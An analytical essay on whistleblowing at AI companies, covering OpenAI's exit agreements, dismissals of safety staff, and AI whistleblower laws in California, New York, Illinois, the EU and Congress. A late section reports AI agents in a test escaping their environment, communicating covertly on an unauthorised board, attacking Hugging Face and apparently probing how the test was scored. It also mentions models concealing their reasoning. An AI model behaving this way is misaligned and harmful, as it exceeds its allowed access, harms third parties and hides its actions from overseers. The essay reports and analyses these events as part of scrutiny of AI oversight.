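The day after Piper's article, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, which meant Kokotajlo could keep his stake. It also released former employees from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise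 was mutual.

AIWI cites a post on the forum LessWrong claiming that the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees and that only five had publicly confirmed their release. That count does not show how many remained bound, because people OpenAI had released had no particular reason to announce it.

Employees who leave before their equity vests never receive it, so a company needs no special clause to withhold it. Jacob Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months when he resigned with his warning about superintelligence, two months before his first shares would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of the company. He could have collected those shares before resigning, so a vesting date may delay a warning without preventing it. But technology companies usually hand over equity in instalments over several years, so an employee who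 waits for one instalment then has the same reason to wait for the next.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter that VentureBeat printed in full. Six of them withheld their names. The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles, which OpenAI has met only in part:

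| What the letter asked of a company | OpenAI's position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Not to use agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or take back vested equity because of it | Gave up most such agreements in May 2024 |
| To offer current and former employees an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Has an anonymous line, but its own departments handle the reports |
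| To let them criticise it openly if they protect trade secrets | Says that it encourages debate, and has let staff criticise it sharply in public |
| Not to retaliate if they publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | Forbids them to reveal trade secrets, except where the law protects the disclosure |

OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

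The request about confidential information is the hardest for a company to grant, because the employee would decide when the other routes had failed. An employee who misjudged that could needlessly reveal a valuable design to competitors. But if the company refuses, outsiders have no way to check a warning like Mrinank Sharma's. An independent expert body that examined the evidence in confidence would avoid both problems.

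OpenAI workers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, according to NM Political Report's *Luján, others, request info on OpenAI allegations*. Five senators then wrote to Altman, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation, and asked whether it followed the same practice itself.

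### Aschenbrenner and Beiermeister

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, two researchers who had worked on safety, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo broke the news in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, but said it was unclear what the two had leaked.

Aschenbrenner had written a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to protect its models and methods from spies, especially Chinese ones. He sent it to the board after a serious security incident. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said that human resources gave him an official warning for sending it, and that OpenAI questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty before dismissing him. He also said OpenAI had told him that the memo was why it was dismissing him and not just warning him. He described the supposed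 leak as a harmless brainstorming document that he had shared with three outside researchers. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that it appreciated his concerns and that they had not led to his departure.

Both sides agree that he shared a document, but they disagree about whether OpenAI would have dismissed him for it if he had never written to the board.

Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice president for product policy, in charge of the rules for how people may use its products. She opposed the company's plan for an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT hold sexually explicit conversations. According to Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, she also thought the company's protections against child exploitation were too weak and that it could not reliably keep adult material away from teenagers. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, after a leave of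 absence, saying she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

Thubron (2026), in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim*, reports that the company's advisory council on well-being had also asked it to reconsider the launch. This makes the fired executive's objection look more reasonable, but it has no bearing on whether she discriminated against anyone. The timing of her dismissal is also weak evidence of retaliation. Someone whose job is to set limits on products will oppose some launch in most months, so almost any date would have looked suspicious.

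### Korbak, Balesni and Wang

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI. All three had publicly voiced alarm about AI and worried in particular that new model designs would make it harder for people to follow an AI system's reasoning. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the evaluation group that investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so safety research can catch up, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

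In September 2026 OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. About a week later, at 2 p.m. on 1 October, managers dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. OpenAI announced that three employees, whom it did not name, had mishandled sensitive information. On 8 October the three gave their own accounts on X, and they and the company have since added details:

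| | What they say OpenAI told them | Their answer | What OpenAI said later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had broken the company's trust by the way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave him no details and nothing in writing | The messaging app Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the only reason |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property | The same |
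| Wang | She had repeatedly opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked, and she reported opening a sensitive message by mistake | The access itself was not the problem |

They also published a letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers keep talking openly with researchers elsewhere. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). According to Financial Express, they claimed that OpenAI had been making up its policies for the Hugging Face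 investigation as it went along. They said that Korbak and Balesni had followed the norms of the time, and that Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing anything and kept his managers informed.

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October, in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) prints in full. They said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the company had dismissed the three, or anyone else, for raising concerns. They agreed with the letter's main recommendations but declined to give details of the case, because they generally keep employment matters private. OpenAI also told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had violated policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation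 group.

A later *Wall Street Journal* report, reprinted by Mint as *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, traced the dismissals to a leak investigation. The Information had published details of the design of OpenAI's Astra model on 1 September. Balesni said investigators told him they suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, of being the source. The investigators asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with Greenblatt and found that some of the three had set their messages to disappear. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI gave this as one reason for dismissing them, though they had not mentioned it in their posts of 8 October. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

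Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and the three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. Balesni says he had the company's permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal for an industry agreement on model designs, and that he first removed the company's secrets from the proposal.

### Why outsiders cannot settle the dispute

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it, which rules they broke, or whether its investigators found who had talked to The Information. The disappearing messages may have contained evidence that would have cleared the researchers or confirmed the company's account.

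Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast about AI risk, argued that OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals were probably a pretext, because it dismissed everyone at the same moment but gave each person a different reason. The leak investigation could also explain this. Investigators who search several people's messages for one leak may find a different breach in each case, and the company might dismiss everybody at once so that nobody could warn the others. The investigation gives OpenAI a motive other than dislike of the researchers' opinions, but it does not show that they leaked anything.

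A search for leaks to a safety researcher starts with people who talk to safety researchers, which may explain why all three were outspoken about safety. If 80 per cent of those people are outspoken, the chance that three picked at random would all be outspoken is about one half. If the company picked three people at random from its whole staff, and one employee in ten is that outspoken, the chance would be 1 in 1,000.

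In OpenAI's defence, it had tolerated blunt criticism. Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Balesni, while still an employee, said that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he could say so. However, managers may object much less to an employee's posts than to his helping auditors who are about to publish a report on the company's failures.

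Wang's case is the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's statement, in which the company promised to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. She says she made such a mistake and reported it immediately. Either she has left something out or OpenAI did not apply its own standard to her. The company's agreement with the letter doesn't help settle which, because, as Mowshowitz observes, it would have said the same whether or not it meant it.

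The most useful comparison would be with people who broke the same rules but had not dissented. The *Journal* reports that security staff questioned other employees too. If some of them had also discussed work on Signal and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain the difference in treatment. The public can't make that comparison, but an outside investigator could with the company's file and the surviving messages.

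The effects on other staff are also uncertain. Korbak, who is a party to the dispute, says former colleagues told him they were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. Those colleagues have not spoken publicly. Mowshowitz noted that former employees criticised the dismissals openly while current ones said nothing, which could be due to fear or ordinary caution about a personnel matter. Less than eight weeks later, more than two dozen people anonymously told Axios about safety doubts inside OpenAI and Anthropic. The dismissals may therefore have discouraged people from putting their names to criticism without stopping the criticism.

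The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI has since reported a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers assessed its safety systems from inside the company, although METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings.

### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's cases

AIWI has tried to look beyond OpenAI. It reviewed more than 70 cases of people who had raised concerns and published 22 of them, six about named people and 16 about anonymous ones. It worked from news reports, official records and the whistleblowers' own accounts. It asked the whistleblowers it could identify to check their entries, but did not ask the companies to.

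The six named cases cover a wider range than the title of the series suggests. Besides Kokotajlo, they include Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents, and Jack Poulson, who resigned over a censored search engine that Google was building for China. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla. Shane Jones objected that Microsoft's image generator produced violent and sexual pictures, and Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020 after managers blocked a paper on the risks of language models. AIWI writes that Google pushed Gebru out, but Google said at the time that she had resigned.

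All six tried internal channels before going outside the company. Three later founded organisations, and one still works for the company they criticised. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed. At least half had legal help. AIWI also found that in every case the company changed something afterwards. For example, Google dropped the search engine, and Microsoft added safety features to its image generator but kept it on sale.

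The six cases do not show that speaking out usually works. If only one warning in ten led to any change, seventy cases would still include about seven successes, enough to fill a list of six. Famous cases are more likely to be successful ones, because a warning that changes a company tends to make the news. Even a random sample of six would be too small to give a good estimate of the risk to a person's job. When one person in a sample of six keeps their job, the true share could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to 64 per cent.

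AIWI also attributes effects too readily. It says in its summary that Kokotajlo's case influenced several pieces of legislation, including a California law on AI safety, but concedes in its account of the case that the direct link is unknown.

Journalists made the 16 anonymous cases public between March 2025 and February 2026. Six concerned OpenAI and five xAI. In one, insiders said that OpenAI had cut the safety testing of its main models from months to days. These cases show what the insiders were worried about, but not what happened to them, since nobody outside knows who most of them are. In another case, OpenAI's security team had reportedly built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories based on leaks with internal messages and documents to find out which employees had seen the information. If the tool works, staff who speak anonymously may end up in the same position as those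 who signed their names.

### What gives dissenters power

Rare skills protect dissenters most, and companies have let their most sought-after researchers speak freely on social media. In a sign of the researchers' influence, a source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that they had "neutered" OpenAI as a force in Washington. Rare skills also make dismissal less damaging. Aschenbrenner, for example, went on to run an investment fund. Few people have such protection. Workers who label data are much easier to replace, though more than 30 current and former labellers for xAI reported that its chatbot, Grok, had produced child sexual abuse material.

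OpenAI employees showed their power most clearly when they sided with management. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, 95 per cent of staff signed a letter demanding his return and the board's resignation, and he was back within days. Transformer notes that Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe apparently did not sign. All four had left by mid-May 2024, though for different reasons. A company can replace a few employees but not nearly all of them, so a dissenter's power depends largely on how many colleagues join in. Coxon had the support of colleagues who still worked at Anthropic.

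Press attention works best when documents support it. OpenAI changed its exit agreements six days after Piper's first article because anyone could read the clause and see what was wrong with it. The October dismissals received at least as much attention. Texas congressman Greg Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers and promised to demand information from the company, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. But OpenAI has stood by the dismissals, and its critics have no document that proves it wrong.

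Wiblin argues that pressure works because companies fear losing staff who come to see them as the villains. His example is Anthropic, which promised to rewrite part of a draft federal bill after critics objected that it would weaken state AI laws. He thinks the promised changes still would not let states stop dangerous training, so the critics got only part of what they wanted.

### What weakens them

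Secrecy inside a company reduces the number of people who could give a warning or confirm one. Suppose that each person who has seen an alarming test result has a 5 per cent chance of speaking out, independently of the others:

| People who have seen the result | Chance that at least one speaks | Chance that at least two do |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 72% |
| 5 | 23% | 2% |

If there are only five witnesses, outsiders will probably hear from none of them, and will almost never hear from more than one. Each of the five is also likely to be less willing to speak than one of 50 would be, because the company would have only five suspects.

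Equity is an obstacle to dissent for employees who have not yet decided to leave. The higher a company's valuation, the more an employee with unvested shares loses by resigning or being dismissed. A large pay package shows how much a company needs someone, but it also gives that person more to lose.

Reorganisations can take away a dissenter's allies. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024 and said it was spreading the work across the company (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). Only three of the ten main contributors to the team's December 2023 grant announcement were still at OpenAI. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024, partly because of limits on what he could publish. Aleksander Mądry, who had led its work on severe risks, moved to another job. A former senior employee told Obsolete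 that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). In February 2026, OpenAI also disbanded its "mission alignment" team and made its leader "chief futurist" (Ropek, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, 2026).

Spreading safety staff among product teams could make the products safer, because specialists would hear about problems earlier. But a researcher who loses a safety team also loses a manager who shares their concerns and can raise them with senior executives. Kokotajlo described a related change at OpenAI, telling Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of AGI, and that this had a "chilling effect". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

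### The case for strict information rules

A company that could never dismiss dissenters for breaking its information rules would in effect exempt them from those rules. AI companies also have valuable secrets. A competitor or foreign government that obtained a new model's design could save years of research and might build the model with fewer safeguards.

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. On 13 October the Justice Department said federal agents had arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, and charged him with hiding it there. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. These are allegations, but they show why the company might worry about its own staff. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*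 reports that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. Five people familiar with the matter said employees had complained to executives and the board for years about weak security.

Those employees were dissenters too, and so was Aschenbrenner when he wrote his memo about spies. A company that takes their warnings seriously has to investigate leaks more aggressively and let fewer people see its secrets. That makes life harder for dissenters who want outside experts to examine its models. OpenAI says it has to defend itself against insiders as well as criminals and foreign states. Its investigators cannot know at the start of an inquiry whether someone who sends disappearing messages to an outsider is a spy or a worried researcher.

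Companies should still make the rules clear to staff. When OpenAI agreed to METR's investigation, Mia Glaese, its vice president for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR would see too little. That disagreement was predictable, and a written list of what he could share would have protected both him and the company. Anthropic has since given METR's staff access much like an employee's and told its own employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as model architectures, so employees can know in advance what to withhold. But an employee who thinks a model's architecture is the danger would still have to convince METR without showing it.

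## What does the law protect, and who outside the company can act on a warning?

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but an AI company can do something very dangerous without breaking any law. The signatories of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter complained of this gap. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", but only from government employees. An engineer at a private AI company therefore usually lacks the protection of a NASA engineer, who can report a dangerous rocket without having to name a law that somebody has broken.

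Suppose an engineer at a large AI company runs 20 tests of whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon. The model refuses in 19 and gives useful help in one. The company releases the model with a safety claim that mentions only the 19 refusals. The engineer thinks the omission hides a serious danger, and managers reply that the omitted test was faulty. The engineer's safe options now depend mainly on where they work.

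### California's SB 53

California wrote SB 53, in force since January 2026, with such warnings in mind. It gives special protection only to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* lists these incidents, which include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring outside a test designed to provoke this.

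The engineer almost certainly qualifies. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably would not have, and neither would a contractor who labels data. Earlier drafts of the law included contractors and unpaid advisers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. The complaint about eligibility is fair, because a programmer who comes across the bad result has seen the same evidence as the engineer.

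Under the statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, a covered employee has grounds for a report if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 itself.

The danger ground has a high threshold. The definition in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) requires "a foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A biological weapon could easily do that much harm. But the definition does not specify how probable a material risk has to be, and dissenters and companies often disagree about probability. If the engineer puts the chance of a deadly attack at 1 in 1,000 and managers put it at one in a million, a court might have to decide whether 1 in 1,000 is material.

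The other ground suits this engineer better. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, so leaving out the bad test may be illegal. The company has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, and managers who thought the test was faulty will claim that defence. Even if it succeeds, the engineer is still protected, provided they reasonably believed the company had broken the law. Colleagues outside the definition can also report a breach under California's general whistleblower law.

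If the company instead publishes all 20 results and still concludes that the risk is low, it has hidden nothing, so an engineer who disagrees has to rely on the danger ground. SB 53 largely closes the legality gap for employees who say their company concealed evidence, but only partly closes it for those who say the company misjudged the evidence.

A protected report can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's manager or another covered employee with the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. The California Legislature's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers* also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees acting on a good-faith belief. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in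 the AI Sector* (2025), the company must send monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries to its officers and directors. The updates make it harder for a company to ignore a report, though they need not give a reasoned reply.

An employee who sues for retaliation has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. This rule helps employees when a company gives another reason for a dismissal, as OpenAI did with Ryan Beiermeister, because the company holds most of the evidence.

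The attorney general has to publish anonymised figures on employees' reports every year from 2027. Until then there is no official count of how often anyone has used the law.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents but does not protect employees. An engineer in New York would rely on section 740 of the state's labour law, which covers warnings about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety and sets no minimum number of deaths. It also protects former employees and independent contractors. The engineer would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body.

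Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the exception among the states, but Illinois has had a similar rule since January 2025. Its general Whistleblower Act protects employees who in good faith tell a supervisor or a government agency about a substantial and specific danger. An engineer there does not have to rely on SB 315, the state's law on frontier AI (the most capable models), for protection.

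In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. It applies to contractors and former staff as well as employees. It does not cover warnings about dangers that break no rule, but more conduct is illegal under the AI Act than under American law. Companies with the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and document the work. Omitting a bad test result could breach those duties, and a careless assessment of the result arguably could too.

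The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it to report anonymously and answer follow-up questions, which avoids one of the main drawbacks of anonymity. The Office can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself, so it is better placed than most authorities to check the engineer's claim. Anyone may use the tool, but an engineer employed in California probably could not get a European court to reverse a dismissal.

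The directive also protects people who go to the press after the authorities fail to act in time, or with good reason to believe that the public is in imminent danger or that an official report would bring retaliation.

### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover current and former employees and contractors throughout the United States. Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. It would protect reports of breaches of federal law, of security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and of failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

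The last category would close most of the legality gap, but if managers reviewed the engineer's bad test and rejected it, the company could argue that they had responded appropriately. The engineer would then have to show a reasonable belief that they had not. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the requirement as good faith, but the bill's text is stricter. Giuliani seems to have sincerely believed his radon readings, and a court could still have found that belief unreasonable.

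Under the bill, an employee could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or people inside the company with authority to act. Like SB 53, it does not cover reports to the press or outside evaluators. Neither the bill nor SB 53 would directly protect a researcher dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, as Tomek Korbak says he was.

Under the bill, someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to court if the department reached no decision within 180 days. The remedies include getting the job back, double back pay and damages. Double back pay would do little to compensate someone who has lost unvested shares worth many times their salary, unless the court counts the shares as damages. The bill allows six years for a lawsuit, but workers may have less time than that suggests, because it borrows its complaint procedure from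 an aviation law that gives them 90 days to complain.

No contract could waive these rights. Whistleblower Network News' *Senator AI Whistleblower Bill Will Bring Transparency and Accountability* quotes Grassley as saying that non-disclosure agreements can be "a way of covering up things that are wrong". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to the chairman of the committee responsible for it.

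In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican objection stopped a separate AI safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner at about the same time.

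Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had also proposed nearly the same protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain, and lawmakers were still negotiating it at the start of December. Any bill Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses. The sponsors would then have to start again, with Democrats in control of both chambers.

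The protections available to the engineer differ as follows:

| Law | Must the report allege a breach of law? | Outsiders who may receive it | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, but otherwise the danger must be catastrophic | State attorney general, federal authorities | Yes |
| New York's labour law, section 740 | No | Public bodies | Yes |
| Illinois's Whistleblower Act | No | Government agencies | Yes |
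| EU whistleblower directive | Yes, and the AI Act counts as law | Authorities, and sometimes the press | Yes |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | No | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress | No |

### Who could check the claim?

Legal protection lets the engineer keep their job, but someone still has to find out whether the warning is right. In this case, that person needs to see the missing result and preferably run the test again.

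A state attorney general can demand documents and sue. Florida has asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But few attorneys general employ people who can judge a biological weapons test. Two laws that California's governor signed in September could help by setting up ways to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors.

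Members of Congress can call witnesses, and committee chairs can usually compel them to appear. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats' oversight plans cover how AI companies disclose safety incidents. More than two dozen House members have also joined a new AI safety caucus that intends to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen. Until something like Grassley's bill passes, an AI employee who takes a warning to Congress has no federal protection designed for that purpose.

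The proposed FRONTIER Act would give insiders a more powerful official to warn. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill would also require developers to report incidents and accept independent reviews. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it would bring the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois under federal law. If that displaced SB 53's employee protections before Congress had passed any of its own, the engineer could write to a stronger regulator but would have less legal protection when doing so. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main authors, is working on a version that would override only weaker state laws.

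Journalists can act faster than any of these officials. They can check a document, such as OpenAI's exit agreement, but can seldom repeat a test on a company's model. In the United States, an engineer who gives them confidential results takes a serious legal risk.

Some organisations advise insiders before they report anything. AIWI lets insiders put anonymous questions to outside experts without revealing confidential information. Psst, another non-profit, lets technology workers deposit what they know in an encrypted store, where its lawyers can look for matching accounts, much like an information escrow. Without naming the model, the engineer could ask an expert what one failure in 20 tests means. The expert might explain that the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 25 per cent, and suggest asking for more tests first. Good advice could improve a sound warning or stop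 a false alarm.

### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face break-in

Outside evaluators are best equipped to check a technical claim, but they generally need the company's permission. The July 2026 incident shows how much they can find out with that permission. OpenAI was testing its AI agents' ability to carry out cyber-attacks when the agents used a previously unknown flaw to escape the test environment. They attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

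OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR and Redwood Research published their own on 26 August. METR called its investigation "brief", and it could have lasted about five weeks at most, counting from the day OpenAI identified its agents. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test would be scored, rather than to steal the answers.

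An anonymous employee could hardly have given the public such an exact account. But investigators who arrive after an incident depend on what the company recorded and agrees to show them. They can count the messages if the logs are complete. The agents' motive is harder to establish, because the evidence includes what the agents wrote about their own reasoning, and some models conceal their reasoning. Readers can't see the logs, so they have to trust METR on both the count and the motive.

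Employees may have noticed some of the weaknesses behind such incidents before any outsider did. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report of 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. If one of those employees had written to California's attorney general before July, SB 53 might not have protected them. A break-in at one company is much less serious than 50 deaths, so the employee would have had to argue that agents capable of it could also do something far worse. Grassley's bill would have required only a specific danger to public safety or national security.

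### Embedded evaluators

Evaluators who already work inside a company might find a problem before it causes an accident. In his essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators this kind of access, and Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match it. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay, but Lau and colleagues note that neither announced a similar commitment.

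By December both companies had begun giving outside evaluators access, Anthropic to METR and OpenAI to METR and Redwood. Zvi Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's evaluators "somewhat embedded". Either company could redact some of the findings, and because both commitments are voluntary, either could also end the access after an embarrassing report. In a White House accord signed on 29 September, six technology companies promised external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings, but the accord is also voluntary.

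Insiders are more useful when a company has embedded evaluators, because the evaluators can follow up a hint. If the company ran 200 safety tests and an evaluator has time to read 20 chosen at random, the evaluator has a 10 per cent chance of reading the one the company left out. If an engineer can say which test to look at, the evaluator can read it that afternoon, and the engineer doesn't have to take any documents out of the building. This works only if employees know that they may talk to evaluators, and the October dismissals at OpenAI may have made its staff less sure that they may.

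### Better warnings or only more of them?

The AI laws are too new to show whether legal protection improves warnings, but there is some evidence from corporate fraud. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, and that share did not rise after Congress strengthened legal protection in 2002. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases, compared with 14 per cent in other industries.

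Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos studied lawsuits under the law that offers these rewards. They found that stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits and to a larger share that ended in a settlement, so paying for information did not lower the quality of claims in fraud cases. Fraud is easier to verify than a warning about a model, however. Grassley's bill also offers no reward, so it resembles the kind of protection that did not raise the employees' share.

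How legal protection affects the quality of warnings depends on whom it persuades to speak. The well-placed person in the earlier examples suspects a danger in 61 of every 1,000 cases and is right in 12 of those 61. If people like this voice a tenth of their suspicions, 1,000 cases produce about six warnings, of which about one is right. If legal protection leads them to voice half, there are about 30 warnings, of which about six are right. Each warning is as credible as before, and five times as many real dangers are reported.

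The outcome is much worse if the 24 or so extra warnings come from people with little evidence. If their warnings have a likelihood ratio of only 2, about one of the 24 will be right, and the share of all warnings that are right falls from 20 to 7 per cent. A requirement of reasonable belief should discourage some of these people, and advice from an outside expert might discourage others. Whether the extra warnings are well founded or not, somebody has to investigate 30 reports instead of six, which a state office without specialists could not do well.

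California's annual figures will eventually show whether reports have increased. To show how good the reports were, the attorney general would also have to record what each investigation found, including cases where an employee's concern was reasonable but wrong.
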